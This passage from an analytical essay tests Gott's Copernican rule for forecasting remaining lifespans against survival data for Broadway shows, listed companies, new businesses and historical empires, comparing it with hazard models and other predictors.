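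In a second check, *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* compares Gott's assumptions about the distribution of lifespans with the running times of all the Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990 and are listed in an online database. The 1990 cut-off gave late openings time to close. The overall fit is poor, but among long-lived shows the actual distribution is close enough, after allowing for length bias, to explain some of Gott's successes.

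At least two of the mechanisms described earlier could explain a falling hazard on Broadway. Maddison suggested that people choose a show partly by how long it has been running, in which case survival itself makes a show less likely to close. *Returns to Information and the survival of Broadway productions* (2025) supports the related idea of increasing returns to information, in which a show's success makes it better known and so more successful. It finds a winner-take-all distribution of revenue among 270 productions that opened between 2011 and 2018. The other explanation is that some shows are hits and others are flops, and the flops close first. Nygren and Simonoff (2007), in *Bright Lights, Big Dreams*, plotted the survival function for 91 shows that opened between 1996 and 1999. It drops steeply at first, because many shows close soon after opening, and then declines slowly. Either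 explanation would produce such a curve.

### The rule at three ages

The mixture includes at least two kinds of show, plays and musicals, and the musicals tended to run longer. Warne (2018) collected data on 429 productions since 1998, nearly all with open-ended runs. The 187 plays ran for an average of 149.5 performances, with a median of 101 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 161.6. The 242 musicals averaged 492.1 performances, with a median of 228.5 and a standard deviation of 762.5.

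These summary figures allow a rough estimate of how a show's chance of closing changes with its age. In a memoryless class, where that chance stays constant, the median lifetime is 69 per cent of the mean and the standard deviation equals the mean. For plays, the median is 68 per cent of the mean and the standard deviation is 108 per cent of it, so plays look very nearly memoryless. For musicals, the figures are 46 and 155 per cent, which suggests that the chance of closing falls with age.

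The table below shows the resulting estimates of median remaining run. The estimates for plays assume a constant hazard. Those for musicals are ranges between two curves that both have Warne's mean and median. One is a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard changes as a power of age, and the other is a close relative of the Pareto distribution in which median remaining life rises linearly with age. Broadway shows usually give eight performances a week.

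| Performances so far | Copernican rule | Plays | Musicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (about six weeks) | 50 more | about 100 more | 250 to 300 more |
| 400 (about a year) | 400 more | about 100 more | 370 to 440 more |
| 1,600 (about four years) | 1,600 more | hardly any last this long | 620 to 770 more |

The rule's estimate is five or six times too short for a six-week-old musical, about right for a year-old one and more than twice too long for a four-year-old one. For plays, it is half the true median at six weeks and four times too long at a year. These comparisons are estimated from a few summary numbers, and the bottom right-hand figure is the least certain. Some of the biggest hits were still running when Warne counted them, so their recorded runs are too short and the true distribution has a longer tail. The rule may therefore be more accurate for established hits than the table implies.

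The rule looks better when plays and musicals are combined. Of Nygren and Simonoff's 91 shows, roughly half closed within 100 performances, which leaves about 45. Under the Copernican rule, one in eight of these, or between five and six, should reach 800. Six had done so when the data ended in May 2000, and two more, Annie Get Your Gun and Fosse, did so later. For shows that had run three months, the rule therefore gave a fair forecast for Broadway as a whole but a poor one for plays and musicals separately.

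### What else predicts a run

A forecaster could know more about a show than its type. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Relating to the Success of Broadway Shows*, Simonoff and Ma (2003) used the same 91 shows, which were all the Tony-eligible openings of three seasons except four with contractually limited runs. They followed the shows until 3 May 2000, when seven were still open. They mainly used a proportional hazards model, which assumes that each characteristic of a show multiplies its hazard by the same factor at every age, but assumes nothing about how the hazard itself changes with age. The model can also include the seven open shows, whose runs are known only to have lasted at least until that date.

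Simonoff and several colleagues later repeated the exercise on productions that opened between 2000 and 2009 (222 shows, according to NYU Stern's *How to Succeed in Show Business*). The table's figures for the later study cover shows that opened between June and February, too early for the producers to hold out for the awards. Each effect assumes the other characteristics stay the same.

| Characteristic | Openings of 1996–1999 | Openings of 2000–2009 |
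|---|---|---|
| Musical rather than play | 62% lower hazard | about 40% longer run |
| Revival rather than new show | no clear effect on the whole run; twice the hazard after the nominations | about 20% shorter run |
| First-week attendance | 1.7% lower hazard for each extra percentage point of seats sold | longer run |
| Each major Tony award | 41% lower hazard | about 60% longer run |
| Each losing nomination | about 30% higher hazard after the awards | about 30% longer run |

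A show that sells 90 per cent of its seats in the first week has a hazard of closing about 30 per cent lower than one that sells 70 per cent. The assumption that each variable changes the hazard by a constant factor failed for the type of show, because the difference between musicals and plays changed over the course of a run. This agrees with Warne's figures, in which the two kinds of show age differently. When Simonoff and Ma gave each type its own baseline hazard, the other effects barely changed.

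Tony Awards are less useful for forecasting than they look because the winners are known only in June. In the later study, nearly 60 per cent of shows that opened between June and February had closed before the nominations came out. The study also found that awards predicted longer runs about as well for these early openings as for shows still open after the ceremony. NYU Stern concludes that a Tony mostly reflects quality the show already had. Kiss of the Spider Woman won the award for best musical ten days after Gott's forecast, and Warne found that winners of that award were 3.1 to 3.6 times more likely to stay open than similar shows.

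Predictors can also stop working. In an earlier study of the 1980–82 seasons, the New York Times review was the strongest predictor of run length. Simonoff and Ma found that it had no effect in the late 1990s, and in the following decade a good Times review went with a slightly shorter run, after controlling for the Daily News review. Losing nominations went with shorter runs in the first of these two periods and longer runs in the second. The pattern for revivals changed too. *Returns to Information and the survival of Broadway productions* reports lower failure rates for revivals than for new productions, as well as for musicals and for shows with more Tony wins. But that study measures survival by the total revenue a show reaches before closing, rather than by time. Simonoff and Ma found that musicals took in roughly $50,000 per performance and other shows $27,000, so a musical can reach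 a given revenue in far fewer performances.

The typical length of runs has also changed. Maddison found that productions tended to survive longer over time, whereas in Warne's more recent data the odds of closing rose by 5.4 to 7.5 per cent for each year later that a show opened. A life table from one period will give misleading forecasts for the next, though a table that is ten years out of date is probably still better than none.

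### How much better are the informed forecasts?

Nygren and Simonoff also fitted an ordinary regression to the logarithm of the number of performances. This gives the nearest thing to a measure of forecast accuracy, which effect sizes don't provide. Attendance, reviews, nominations and awards together accounted for 37 per cent of the variation between shows, or 28 per cent when they dropped the seven open shows.

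If the regression's errors are roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, its 95 per cent interval for a show's total run has an upper end about 27 times its lower end. The ratio is a little over 50 for an interval based only on the spread of run lengths in the sample, which amounts to a simple life table, and 1,521 for Gott's Copernican interval. The comparison favours the regression, which used awards that nobody knew about on opening night and which Nygren and Simonoff judged on the same shows they fitted it to. Gott's interval also covers the remaining run rather than the total run. Even so, most of the narrowing comes from knowing how long Broadway shows tend to last, and the reviews and awards reduce the ratio by a further factor of about two.

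An estimate based on a show's age has the advantage over a forecast from its characteristics that it rises as the run continues. To show that leaving out unfinished runs biases a forecast, Nygren and Simonoff used the regression without the seven open shows to predict how long those shows would run. Every prediction was too low. The table compares these predictions with the final totals and with each show's Copernican median on 3 May 2000, which is twice its number of performances by that date.

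| Show | Performances by 3 May 2000 | Regression's prediction | Copernican median | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie Get Your Gun | 482 | 273 | 964 | 1,045 |
| Cabaret | 841 | 621 | 1,682 | 2,377 |
| Chicago | 1,437 | 594 | 2,874 | still running in December 2026 |
| Footloose | 639 | 82 | 1,278 | 709 |
| Fosse | 543 | 242 | 1,086 | 1,093 |
| Jekyll & Hyde | 1,257 | 105 | 2,514 | 1,543 |
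| The Lion King | 1,036 | 338 | 2,072 | still running in December 2026 |

The age rule was closer for all seven shows, and for Fosse it was off by only seven performances. The comparison was partly unfair to the regression, which did not account for the shows having already survived for more than a year. In every case it predicted a total that the show had already passed. The proportional hazards model did somewhat better but had the same problem, with an expected run of 175 performances for Footloose and 310 for Jekyll & Hyde. A better informed forecast would start from the show's characteristics and recalculate the remaining run, given that the show is still open, each time a forecast is needed. The hazard model allows this because it estimates a whole survival curve for each show.

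The seven shows suggest that the list of predictors left out most of what kept them going. Footloose ran for 709 performances despite winning no Tony awards and getting a poor review in the Daily News. In such a case, a forecaster can learn something from the show's age that isn't in the reviews. Producers know more than a forecaster can learn from either, because they can compare the weekly takings with the cost of staying open, which Warne puts at an average of $665,000 a week for a musical and $468,000 for a play. That comparison is a much more direct sign of trouble than the number of performances.

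Warne notes that more plays in recent years have had limited runs, with a closing date fixed before the first performance. Producers sometimes extend these runs or cut them short, but the announced date is still a better forecast than any estimate based on the show's age.

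## Companies

The end of a company is harder to date than that of a Broadway show, because so many companies disappear in mergers. The risk of ending hardly changes with age among companies listed on a stock exchange, but among new businesses it falls steeply for the first ten to fifteen years.

### Listed companies

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) used Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, to study 26,561 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born in the year it first reported sales in the database and as dead in the year it stopped. A company's age in the study is therefore roughly the time since it was listed, which can be far less than the time since it was founded.

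The lifespans of companies that both appeared and disappeared within those sixty years closely follow an exponential curve, with a half-life (the time in which half of a group disappears) of about seven years. But this sample leaves out the 6,873 companies that were still reporting sales in 2009, many of them long-lived. It took almost twelve years for half of the companies first listed in 1975 to disappear, and that figure drops by more than two years if the count omits those that lasted until 2009.

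Daepp and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, which also counts the survivors, as the hazard model did for Broadway shows that were still running. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate is the number of companies that ended divided by the total years lived by all the companies, including the survivors. For example, if ten companies live for a total of 100 years and four of them end, the estimated hazard is 4 per cent a year. The estimate for the whole data set was 5.8 per cent a year, giving a half-life of just under twelve years. For 1975 to 2009, when the records are more complete, the estimated hazard was 5.1 per cent a year. Two methods that estimate the losses at each age separately gave half-lives of 10.5 and 10.8 years. Lifespans were roughly exponential in every sector of the economy.

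With a constant hazard of 5.8 per cent a year, the median time a company stays listed is another twelve years, whether it has been listed for three, twelve or sixty. The Copernican rule's estimates for those companies are three, twelve and sixty more years. It gives the oldest company even odds of another sixty years, but sixty years is five half-lives, so with the constant hazard the chance is about 1 in 32.

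Few of the endings were failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of them, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. Another 15.2 per cent of the companies lost or gave up their listing, and 28 per cent were classed as "other". Daepp and colleagues found that the hazard was roughly constant for both mergers and real closures, though the two rates differed slightly.

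The forecast depends heavily on what counts as the end of a company. If only bankruptcy and liquidation count, the hazard is less than half a per cent a year and the median remaining life is about 150 years. This assumes that companies that merged were no more likely than others to fail, which is doubtful, since a struggling company often looks for a buyer. For a company listed for sixty years, the Copernican estimate of sixty more is less than half the median on this definition, but five times too long if mergers also count.

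### Companies that last for centuries

If companies had a constant hazard, almost none would become very old. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if 100 million companies worldwide had a hazard of 10 per cent a year, about 4,500 would reach a hundred years and none would reach two hundred. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years, and Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578, went into liquidation only in 2006.

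Part of this conflict arises because the 10 per cent rate is close to the estimate that leaves out surviving companies. At the corrected rate of 5.8 per cent, about 300,000 of the 100 million companies would reach a hundred years and about 900 would reach two hundred. We would still expect none to reach four hundred, so a constant hazard cannot explain the oldest companies.

The fitted curves also support this. To match the data, Daepp and colleagues had to include a constant representing a share of companies that never end, 7.5 per cent for the full period and 23.5 per cent for 1975 to 2009. They took this as a sign that more companies have extremely long lives than a constant hazard would allow. Read literally, the curve for the full period gives a median remaining life of 10.5 years at listing, 12 after ten years, 15 after twenty and 28 after thirty, which is a Lindy effect in the broad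 sense. The last figure is uncertain because the constant partly reflects where the data stop.

For a company listed for thirty years, the same study therefore supports a median of 12 to 28 more years, and the Copernican estimate of thirty is not far outside that range. For one listed for sixty, the median of twelve is an extrapolation from much younger companies. Only 160 companies reported sales in all sixty years, and the early records overrepresent survivors, since every company in the database in 1950 lasted at least 19 years. The evidence against the Copernican rule is much stronger for recently listed companies, whose remaining time it greatly underestimates.

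### New businesses

Most businesses are never listed on a stock exchange. A table in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) tracks 569,419 American establishments from their opening. An establishment is usually a single place of business, so each of a company's shops counts separately, including a new branch of an existing chain.

In one group of new businesses, 20.4 per cent closed in the first year and 14.4 per cent of the remainder closed in the second. The yearly loss had fallen to 5.9 per cent by the tenth year and stayed at around 4 per cent from the seventeenth year to the twenty-third, when 18 per cent of the original group was left. Rim (2025) reports in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* that about 13 per cent of establishments survive thirty years.

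The table below uses these counts. The last row, and the median for ten-year-olds, depend on Rim's rounded figure.

| Age in years | Closed within the next year | Chance of doubling that age | Median further life | Copernican rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4% | 86% | 6.5 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 8.8% | 68% | 10.5 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 5.5% | 60% | 14 to 15 years | 10 years |
| 15 | 5.6% | about 51% | about 15 years | 15 years |

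New businesses show a Lindy effect, but only in the broad version. Their median remaining life rises with age, but much less than proportionally. It is 6.5 times the business's age at one year and about equal to its age at fifteen. The Copernican rule's 50 per cent interval covers only 27 per cent of one-year-old businesses and 45 per cent of five-year-olds. Its median estimate is right at about fifteen years. If 4 per cent of the surviving businesses continue to close each year, the estimate will be too long at every later age, because median remaining life can then never exceed 17 years. The estimate for a thirty-year-old business would be nearly twice as long as it should be.

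The yearly loss also depends on the calendar year. It rose from 5.2 to 6.3 per cent between March 2008 and March 2009, during the recession, and the rise was unrelated to the businesses turning fifteen.

Despite such bumps, the life table has changed little. For establishments that opened in 2013, the 1994 group's survival rates would have predicted the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures to within two percentage points in each of the first ten years. After ten years, 34.7 per cent were still open, compared with 33.6 per cent of the 1994 group. The five-year rate was 51.6 per cent for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 (Axios, 2025) and 49.6 per cent for the 1994 group. Old life tables are much less reliable for Broadway shows.

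The newest figures are lower, but they cover only Florida. WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026) reports on 75,380 establishments that opened in the year to March 2021. After one year 23.4 per cent had closed, and after five years 45.2 per cent were still open, down from 49.4 per cent for the group that opened a year earlier. As in the other figures, losses shrink each year.

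### The post-war figures

The physicists Richmond and Roehner, in *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022), fitted a power law to data that the economist Josef Steindl had published on American start-ups from 1947 to 1954. The fitted share of companies surviving to age t was 0.60 × t^(−0.48), which makes the hazard 0.48/t. This is a Pareto distribution, so it produces the narrow Lindy effect. The share surviving halves each time age increases by a factor of 2^(1/0.48), or about 4.2, so the median remaining life is about 3.2 times the present age. Under this fit, a company of any age has a 72 per cent chance of reaching twice that age, compared with 50 per cent under Gott's Copernican rule.

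However, the data stop at ten years. Under this law, a two-year-old company has a median of about six and a half years left, which the data can confirm. A five-year-old company has a median of sixteen years left, which would take it to 21, more than twice the age of the oldest company in the series. The 1994 establishments suggest that the proportion would not have held, because their median remaining life was three times their age only when they were about three years old. Richmond and Roehner themselves found that neither a power law nor an exponential fits the survival of start-ups since 1994.

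They also suggest that young companies have become more likely to die since the war, perhaps because starting a company now takes little capital and closing one costs little. This is hard to accept given their own curve, in which 60 per cent of the post-war companies survive their first year and 20 per cent survive ten, compared with 80 and 34 per cent of the establishments that opened in 1994. The hazard is higher for the 1994 establishments only from about the sixth year on.

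### Do old companies wear out?

Richmond and Roehner argue that the hazard falls until a company is 20 to 30 years old and then rises exponentially, like the death rate of human adults, which doubles about every ten years. If they are right, the Copernican rule would overestimate how long old companies will last, and the error would grow with age.

For the rising part of the curve, Richmond and Roehner used the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. They found that 53 companies from the first index, in 1984, were missing from the 2021 list, and looked up on Wikipedia when each had begun and ended. The lifetimes ranged from 13 years, for an oil company, to 259, for a brewery. The hazard they calculated was uneven, but an exponential curve fitted it reasonably well. They extended that curve to predict a maximum lifetime of 283 years.

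Fifty-three companies is a small sample, and Richmond and Roehner acknowledge that it counts takeovers as deaths. A more serious problem is that it contains only companies that had ended and omits those still in the index. When Daepp and colleagues left out the survivors, their estimated half-life fell from around eleven or twelve years to seven.

Moreover, a company had to exist in 1984 to enter the sample. If the brewery, founded in the eighteenth century, had closed after fifty years, it would never have been in the index. Suppose that every FTSE 100 company has had the same chance of ending each year since 1984, whatever its age. A company that was 50 years old in 1984 and ended by 2021 would have a recorded lifetime of 50 to 87 years, and one that was 200 years old would have a recorded lifetime of 200 to 237 years. These figures mostly reflect how old the companies were when the index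 began. If one then calculates the hazard as though every company had been at risk from its founding, few seem to end young and all have ended by the age of 259, so the calculated hazard has to rise towards the end, even in a memoryless class.

A sound test would count each company's years only from 1984, include the survivors, and compare the yearly rates at which younger and older members were lost. Until someone does this, the FTSE 100 figures are not evidence that companies wear out.

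Richmond and Roehner also see a hint that the hazard among start-ups since 1994 reaches a minimum at around age twenty. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts, the yearly loss stays between 3.8 and 4.3 per cent from age 17 to 23, with no upward trend. Rim's figure for thirty-year-olds implies an average yearly loss of 4 to 5 per cent from then until age thirty, which fits either a flat or a slightly rising hazard.

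They explain the shape of the curve by comparing a company's departments to the organs of a body. In their model, a young company dies when any one department fails, and a mature company dies only when all of them have failed. In the simplest case, each of p departments has a lifespan equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The number of young companies that die at age x is then proportional to (1−x)^(p−1), which falls with age. But dividing by the share of companies still alive at that age gives a hazard of p/(1−x), which rises. In this form the model does not produce the falling hazard of young companies that it is supposed to explain.

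### Three liabilities

Sociologists who study organizations explain how the hazard changes with age in terms of "liabilities". Arthur Stinchcombe described the oldest of these, the liability of newness, in 1965. A new organization is more likely to fail than an old one because its staff have to learn their roles and it has no established customers or reputation. If this effect dominates, the hazard falls with age and the broad Lindy effect holds. The Copernican rule also requires the hazard to equal one divided by the age, which Stinchcombe's account does not imply. The 1994 establishments had a hazard well below that value in their early years.

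Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler proposed a liability of adolescence in 1990 after studying businesses in West Germany. The founders' capital carries even a badly run business through its first months, and the hazard peaks only when the money runs out. An age rule would be least accurate at the very beginning, when it would predict only three more months for a three-month-old business that its starting capital still protects. Daepp and colleagues saw traces of this pattern among listed companies, fewer of which disappeared in the first few years than an exponential curve would predict. They suggest that the money raised by going public may be the reason. Yearly counts of new businesses are too coarse to show a peak within the first twelve months.

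Under the liability of obsolescence, unlike the liability of newness, older companies are at greater risk. A company adapts to the market in which it grew up, so it is more exposed than a newer rival when technology or tastes change. Under the related liability of senescence, the risk comes from rules and stale relationships that build up inside a company, whatever happens in its market. In both cases the hazard eventually rises with age, so an age rule will overestimate the remaining life of old companies. Under obsolescence, the hazard also depends on how fast the industry is changing, so a company's age would matter little in a stable trade.

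All of these could affect the same company at once, and the economist Alex Coad has argued that they are small deviations from a distribution of lifetimes that is close to exponential. Such a distribution describes listed companies fairly well, but not new businesses, because the share of them lost each year falls from 20 to 4 per cent as they age.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers handle size. Older businesses tend to be larger. According to QualityInfo's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*, establishments that opened before March 1993 made up 14 per cent of the US total in March 2025 and employed 38 per cent of the workers. The survivors of the 1994 group averaged 7.3 workers at the start and 22.7 by 2017. Larger companies also last longer, so comparing only companies of equal size removes one of the main benefits of growing old. With such controls,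 James Ranger-Moore estimated in 1997 that a ten-year-old company has about four times the hazard of a one-year-old, while the raw counts show hazard falling with age. An estimate like this might be useful to someone who knows a company's age and size, but the raw counts are the right guide for someone who knows only its age.

### What other information adds

A new business's chance of survival depends heavily on its industry. Of the establishments that opened in 2013, 50.5 per cent of those in agriculture, forestry and fishing survived for ten years, compared with 29.1 per cent in the information industry and 24.5 per cent in mining and oil extraction. Survival also varies by place and year. Axios reported five-year survival rates ranging from 41.1 per cent in Washington State to 57.6 per cent in West Virginia. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, first-year survival has ranged from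 71.4 per cent for businesses that opened on the southern Atlantic coast in 2008 to 84.6 per cent for those that opened on the Pacific coast in 2021.

Much of this difference has disappeared by the age of five. Of the establishments in the 2013 group that reached five, 69 per cent also reached ten. The share ranged from 61 per cent in mining to 81 per cent in utilities, so the Copernican rule's forecast of 50 per cent was too low in all nineteen industries. The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. For the five-year-olds, the Copernican rule scores 0.25, and a forecast from the 1994 life table, which uses only age, scores about 0.22. Adding the exact rate for each industry would lower that by only about 0.002.

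For larger companies, forecasters can also use the accounts. In 1968 the finance professor Edward Altman combined five accounting ratios into a single number, the Z-score, to distinguish 33 manufacturers that had gone bankrupt from 33 that had not. Using accounts published in the year before bankruptcy, the score identified 31 of the 33 failures and misclassified one healthy company. It identified 72 per cent of the failures two years ahead and 48 per cent three years ahead. Altman pointed out that one of the ratios, retained earnings divided by total assets, partly measures age, because a young company has had little time to accumulate profits.

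Those results overstate the model's accuracy, since half of Altman's sample was bankrupt and Altman had fitted the score to the same companies. Among 1,000 listed companies with the hazard that Daepp and colleagues estimated, about 58 would disappear in a year, but only two or three through bankruptcy. With Altman's error rates, the score would flag nearly all of these, along with about thirty companies that would not go bankrupt.

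In 2001 Tyler Shumway tested how much age adds to such a model by fitting a hazard model to about 300 bankruptcies of listed companies between 1962 and 1992. Age, measured as the number of years a company had traded on the exchange, had no statistically significant effect once the model included accounting ratios. The most useful predictors were a company's size by stock market value, its recent share returns and the volatility of those returns. When Shumway combined these with accounting ratios, about three quarters of the bankruptcies fell among the tenth of companies that the model ranked as riskiest. So age adds little to a forecast of bankruptcy among listed companies, which is consistent with the nearly constant hazard in Compustat.

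Credit ratings also separate safe companies from risky ones over short periods. In S&P's long-run averages, about a quarter of companies in its lowest grades, CCC and below, default within a year, compared with well under 1 per cent of those rated BBB. But a default is a missed payment, and many companies survive one.

Takeovers are the most common way for a listed company to end, and both ratings and bankruptcy models leave them out. Krishna Palepu built a model in 1986 to predict takeovers from public financial data and tried it on 1,117 companies, 30 of which received a bid the following year. It flagged 625 as likely targets, including 24 of the 30. A flagged company therefore had a 3.8 per cent chance of a bid, against 2.7 per cent for a company picked at random.

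## Empires and states

Empires, like listed companies, often end when a rival takes them over, but historians can date their beginnings and ends much less exactly. Researchers who have measured how long empires and states last disagree about how age affects their risk of ending. Some find a constant hazard, so age does not help predict remaining life. Others find that the hazard rises for about two centuries after a state forms and then levels off. Expected remaining life does not grow with age in either case, so neither finding supports a Lindy effect.

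### Constant hazard or ageing

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600, using dates the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled in the 1970s. Their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, with a mean of about 220 years. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from a database that economists had built to study trade. The mean was 298 years, the standard deviation 310 and the median 210. An exponential distribution with that mean has a standard deviation of 298 and a median of 207. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a study of alien civilizations, also fits an exponential distribution to the lifetimes of past human civilizations, with a mean of 336 years, but says that the sample is unrepresentative and biased.

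Ciliberti attributes the constant hazard to competition. An empire's rivals are also adapting, so having survived for centuries gives it no lasting advantage.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used survival analysis on 324 premodern states and found instead that the risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries, then stayed about the same. But the risk of dying for human adults keeps climbing with age, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Each year that a young state survives therefore slightly shortens its expected future, while states older than about 200 years have roughly the same prospects whatever their age.

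Scheffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second database, Seshat, with 291 polities, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). This check is only partly independent, because the compilers of the main database, MOROS, took some of its entries from Seshat.

Two smaller studies disagree more. In *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, Harper finds that civilizations between 3000 BC and AD 1000 had Type I survivorship, an ecological term meaning that most lasted a long time and then ended at similar ages. A study of 22 Chinese dynasties found that their durations followed a power law, which would mean a Lindy effect. Yet Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years, and a power law has no upper limit. The limit depends on how historians count dynasties. The Han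 ruled for about four centuries, but a usurper interrupted their rule for sixteen years, and many historians count a Western Han and an Eastern Han of about two centuries each. With only 22 cases, a few such decisions can change the shape of the distribution.

### The rule at 20, 200 and 1,000 years

The table compares the Copernican rule's median with the median remaining life under each finding. The constant-hazard column uses Ciliberti's mean of 298 years. The rising-hazard column illustrates the pattern that Scheffer and colleagues describe. It assumes a yearly hazard that climbs evenly from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent over the first two centuries and then stays there, which gives a mean lifetime of about 293 years.

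| Present age | Copernican rule | Constant hazard | Rising, then level hazard | Chance of doubling that age (constant hazard) | Coverage of Gott's 50% interval (constant hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20 more | 207 more | 214 more | 94% | 16% |
| 200 years | 200 more | 207 more | 173 more | 51% | 67% |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 more | 207 more | 173 more | 3% | 33% |

The two findings differ by a few decades at most. The Copernican rule gives an estimate about ten times too short for a twenty-year-old empire and about five times too long for a thousand-year-old one.

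The rule's near-perfect estimate at 200 years is a coincidence. Its estimate of remaining life starts at zero and rises by a year every year, while the true median stays at 207 years, so the two agree only when an empire is 207 years old. With Arbesman's mean of 220 years they would agree at 152, and with a mean of 336 years at 233. An empire's risk of ending does not change at the age where they agree. Testing the rule only on empires about two centuries old would make it look excellent but would not show how age affects survival.

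An interval based only on how long empires tend to last is better than Gott's. Under the constant hazard, an empire of any age has a 50 per cent chance of ending between 86 and 413 years from now. Gott's 50 per cent interval is 7 to 60 years for the youngest empire in the table and 333 to 3,000 years for the oldest.

The 168 empires on Ciliberti's list have a median lifespan of 210 years, so about 84 lasted at least that long. If the Copernican rule held from there on, about 18 of those 84 would have reached a thousand years. The constant hazard predicts about six. The actual number is close to five, since the five longest-lived empires on the list all passed a thousand years, three of them only just.

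The rule does better for the oldest empires. Two of those five, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, lasted around 2,000 years, so they doubled their age after reaching a thousand. Under the constant hazard, each had about a 3 per cent chance of doing this. The tail of the distribution may therefore be longer than an exponential curve allows. But the continuity of these two entries is the easiest to doubt. Several dynasties ruled Elam in turn, and the Pandyas spent long periods under rival kings. The same list treats every Chinese dynasty as a separate empire, and if it treated Elam that way, Elam would become several empires with ordinary lifespans.

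### Rome, Byzantium and other matters of bookkeeping

Scheffer and colleagues' database comes from Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) defines a state as a set of central institutions that use coercion to extract resources from a territorially bounded population and impose rules on it. The territory must extend beyond a single city. Ciliberti's empires must have a ruling polity and at least one subordinate polity. Many small kingdoms would qualify only as states, so the two studies partly describe different things.

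They also treat long-lived cases differently. Kemp left out 30 polities because their statehood was unclear or their dates were too uncertain or contested, including Elam and Venice, two of Ciliberti's five longest. Ciliberti appears to count Rome and Byzantium as separate empires of just over a thousand years each, in which case Rome's span must include the Republic. Kemp counts the change from Republic to Empire as the end of one state and the start of another. MOROS also records a change of ruling dynasty as an end, even if the administration carried on.

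An age rule's prediction depends heavily on the starting date. Suppose someone in AD 400 had applied the Copernican rule to Rome. Counting from the traditional founding of the Republic in 509 BC, Rome was 908 years old, which gives a median end date of 1308. Counting from Augustus in 27 BC, it was 426 years old, which gives 826. If the division of the empire in 395 began a new state, it was five years old, which gives 405. The western empire fell in 476. Constantinople fell to crusaders in 1204 and to the Ottomans in 1453, and either date can serve as the end of Byzantium. Where experts disagree on dates, Kemp records both the lowest and the highest credible estimate.

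Splitting long histories could help produce the pattern that Scheffer and colleagues found. Cutting a thousand-year life into four removes one very old state and adds four endings at around 250 years, which raises the measured hazard at that age. Missing records could make the hazard among young states look lower than it was, because a kingdom that collapsed after five years is less likely to appear in an encyclopedia than one that lasted a century. Missing records could easily explain a low risk in the first few decades, but they are a less convincing explanation for a rise that continues for two centuries.

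### How much a p-value of 0.71 shows

Ciliberti checked the exponential curve with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed survival function and the fitted one. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, was 0.71. A value below 0.05 would normally count as evidence against the curve. Ciliberti notes that a high value does not prove the lifetimes are exponential.

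The test was lenient because its standard tables are meant for a curve chosen before seeing the data. Ciliberti took the mean from the same 168 empires, which pulls the curve towards the data and shrinks the gap between them. Corrected tables exist for this case, but using them would not overturn the result. A p-value of 0.71 with 168 cases corresponds to a gap of about 5 percentage points, and the threshold for rejecting the curve is about 10 points in the standard tables and about 8 in the corrected ones.

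The larger problem is that a test on 168 cases can't reliably detect mild ageing. The rising hazard in the table above doubles over two centuries, yet its survival function never differs by more than 7 percentage points from an exponential curve with the same mean. A sample of 168 empires with that hazard would usually pass Ciliberti's test. If the hazard tripled, the largest difference would be about 10 points, and the test would miss it perhaps half the time. The test therefore provides evidence against a steep rise in the hazard of large empires but little evidence about a gentle one.

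*A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data* (2018) describes a more direct test, based on memorylessness. In a memoryless class, the share of members that survive to age x + y equals the share that survive to x multiplied by the share that survive to y. The test looks for the ages at which these two quantities differ most. Arbesman accepted that more complex equations could describe his empires more precisely, according to Isegoria's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011).

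On current evidence, I would give most weight to the pattern the studies share, in which the hazard is flat or rises somewhat with age among young states and is flat among old ones.

### Signs of decline

Scheffer and colleagues list reasons why states might wear out, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that serve a narrow elite. They also point to slower recovery from crises. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States went through cycles that ended in crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery took longer than the one before.

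*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reports a computer simulation of the Old World that produces a similar time scale by a different mechanism. A state's population grows until more people seek elite positions than there are positions to fill, and the state then breaks down. States that start on empty plains take about 500 years to reach this point, but their successors start with larger populations and last only around 200. Only about 30 per cent of the simulated states end this way. Growing neighbours annex the rest, at a time that depends on the neighbour as well as on the annexed state's age.

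Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose that the burden of administration grows exponentially and eventually outweighs the gains from expansion. In their model, territory grows at a yearly rate of r(1 − e^(αt)), where t is the time measured from the peak, r is the early growth rate and α is the growth rate of the burden. Growth stops at the peak, and the empire then shrinks faster and faster. The fitted α for the British Empire is about 7 per cent a year. For comparison, Britain's Colonial Service grew by 5 to 7 per cent a year, from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

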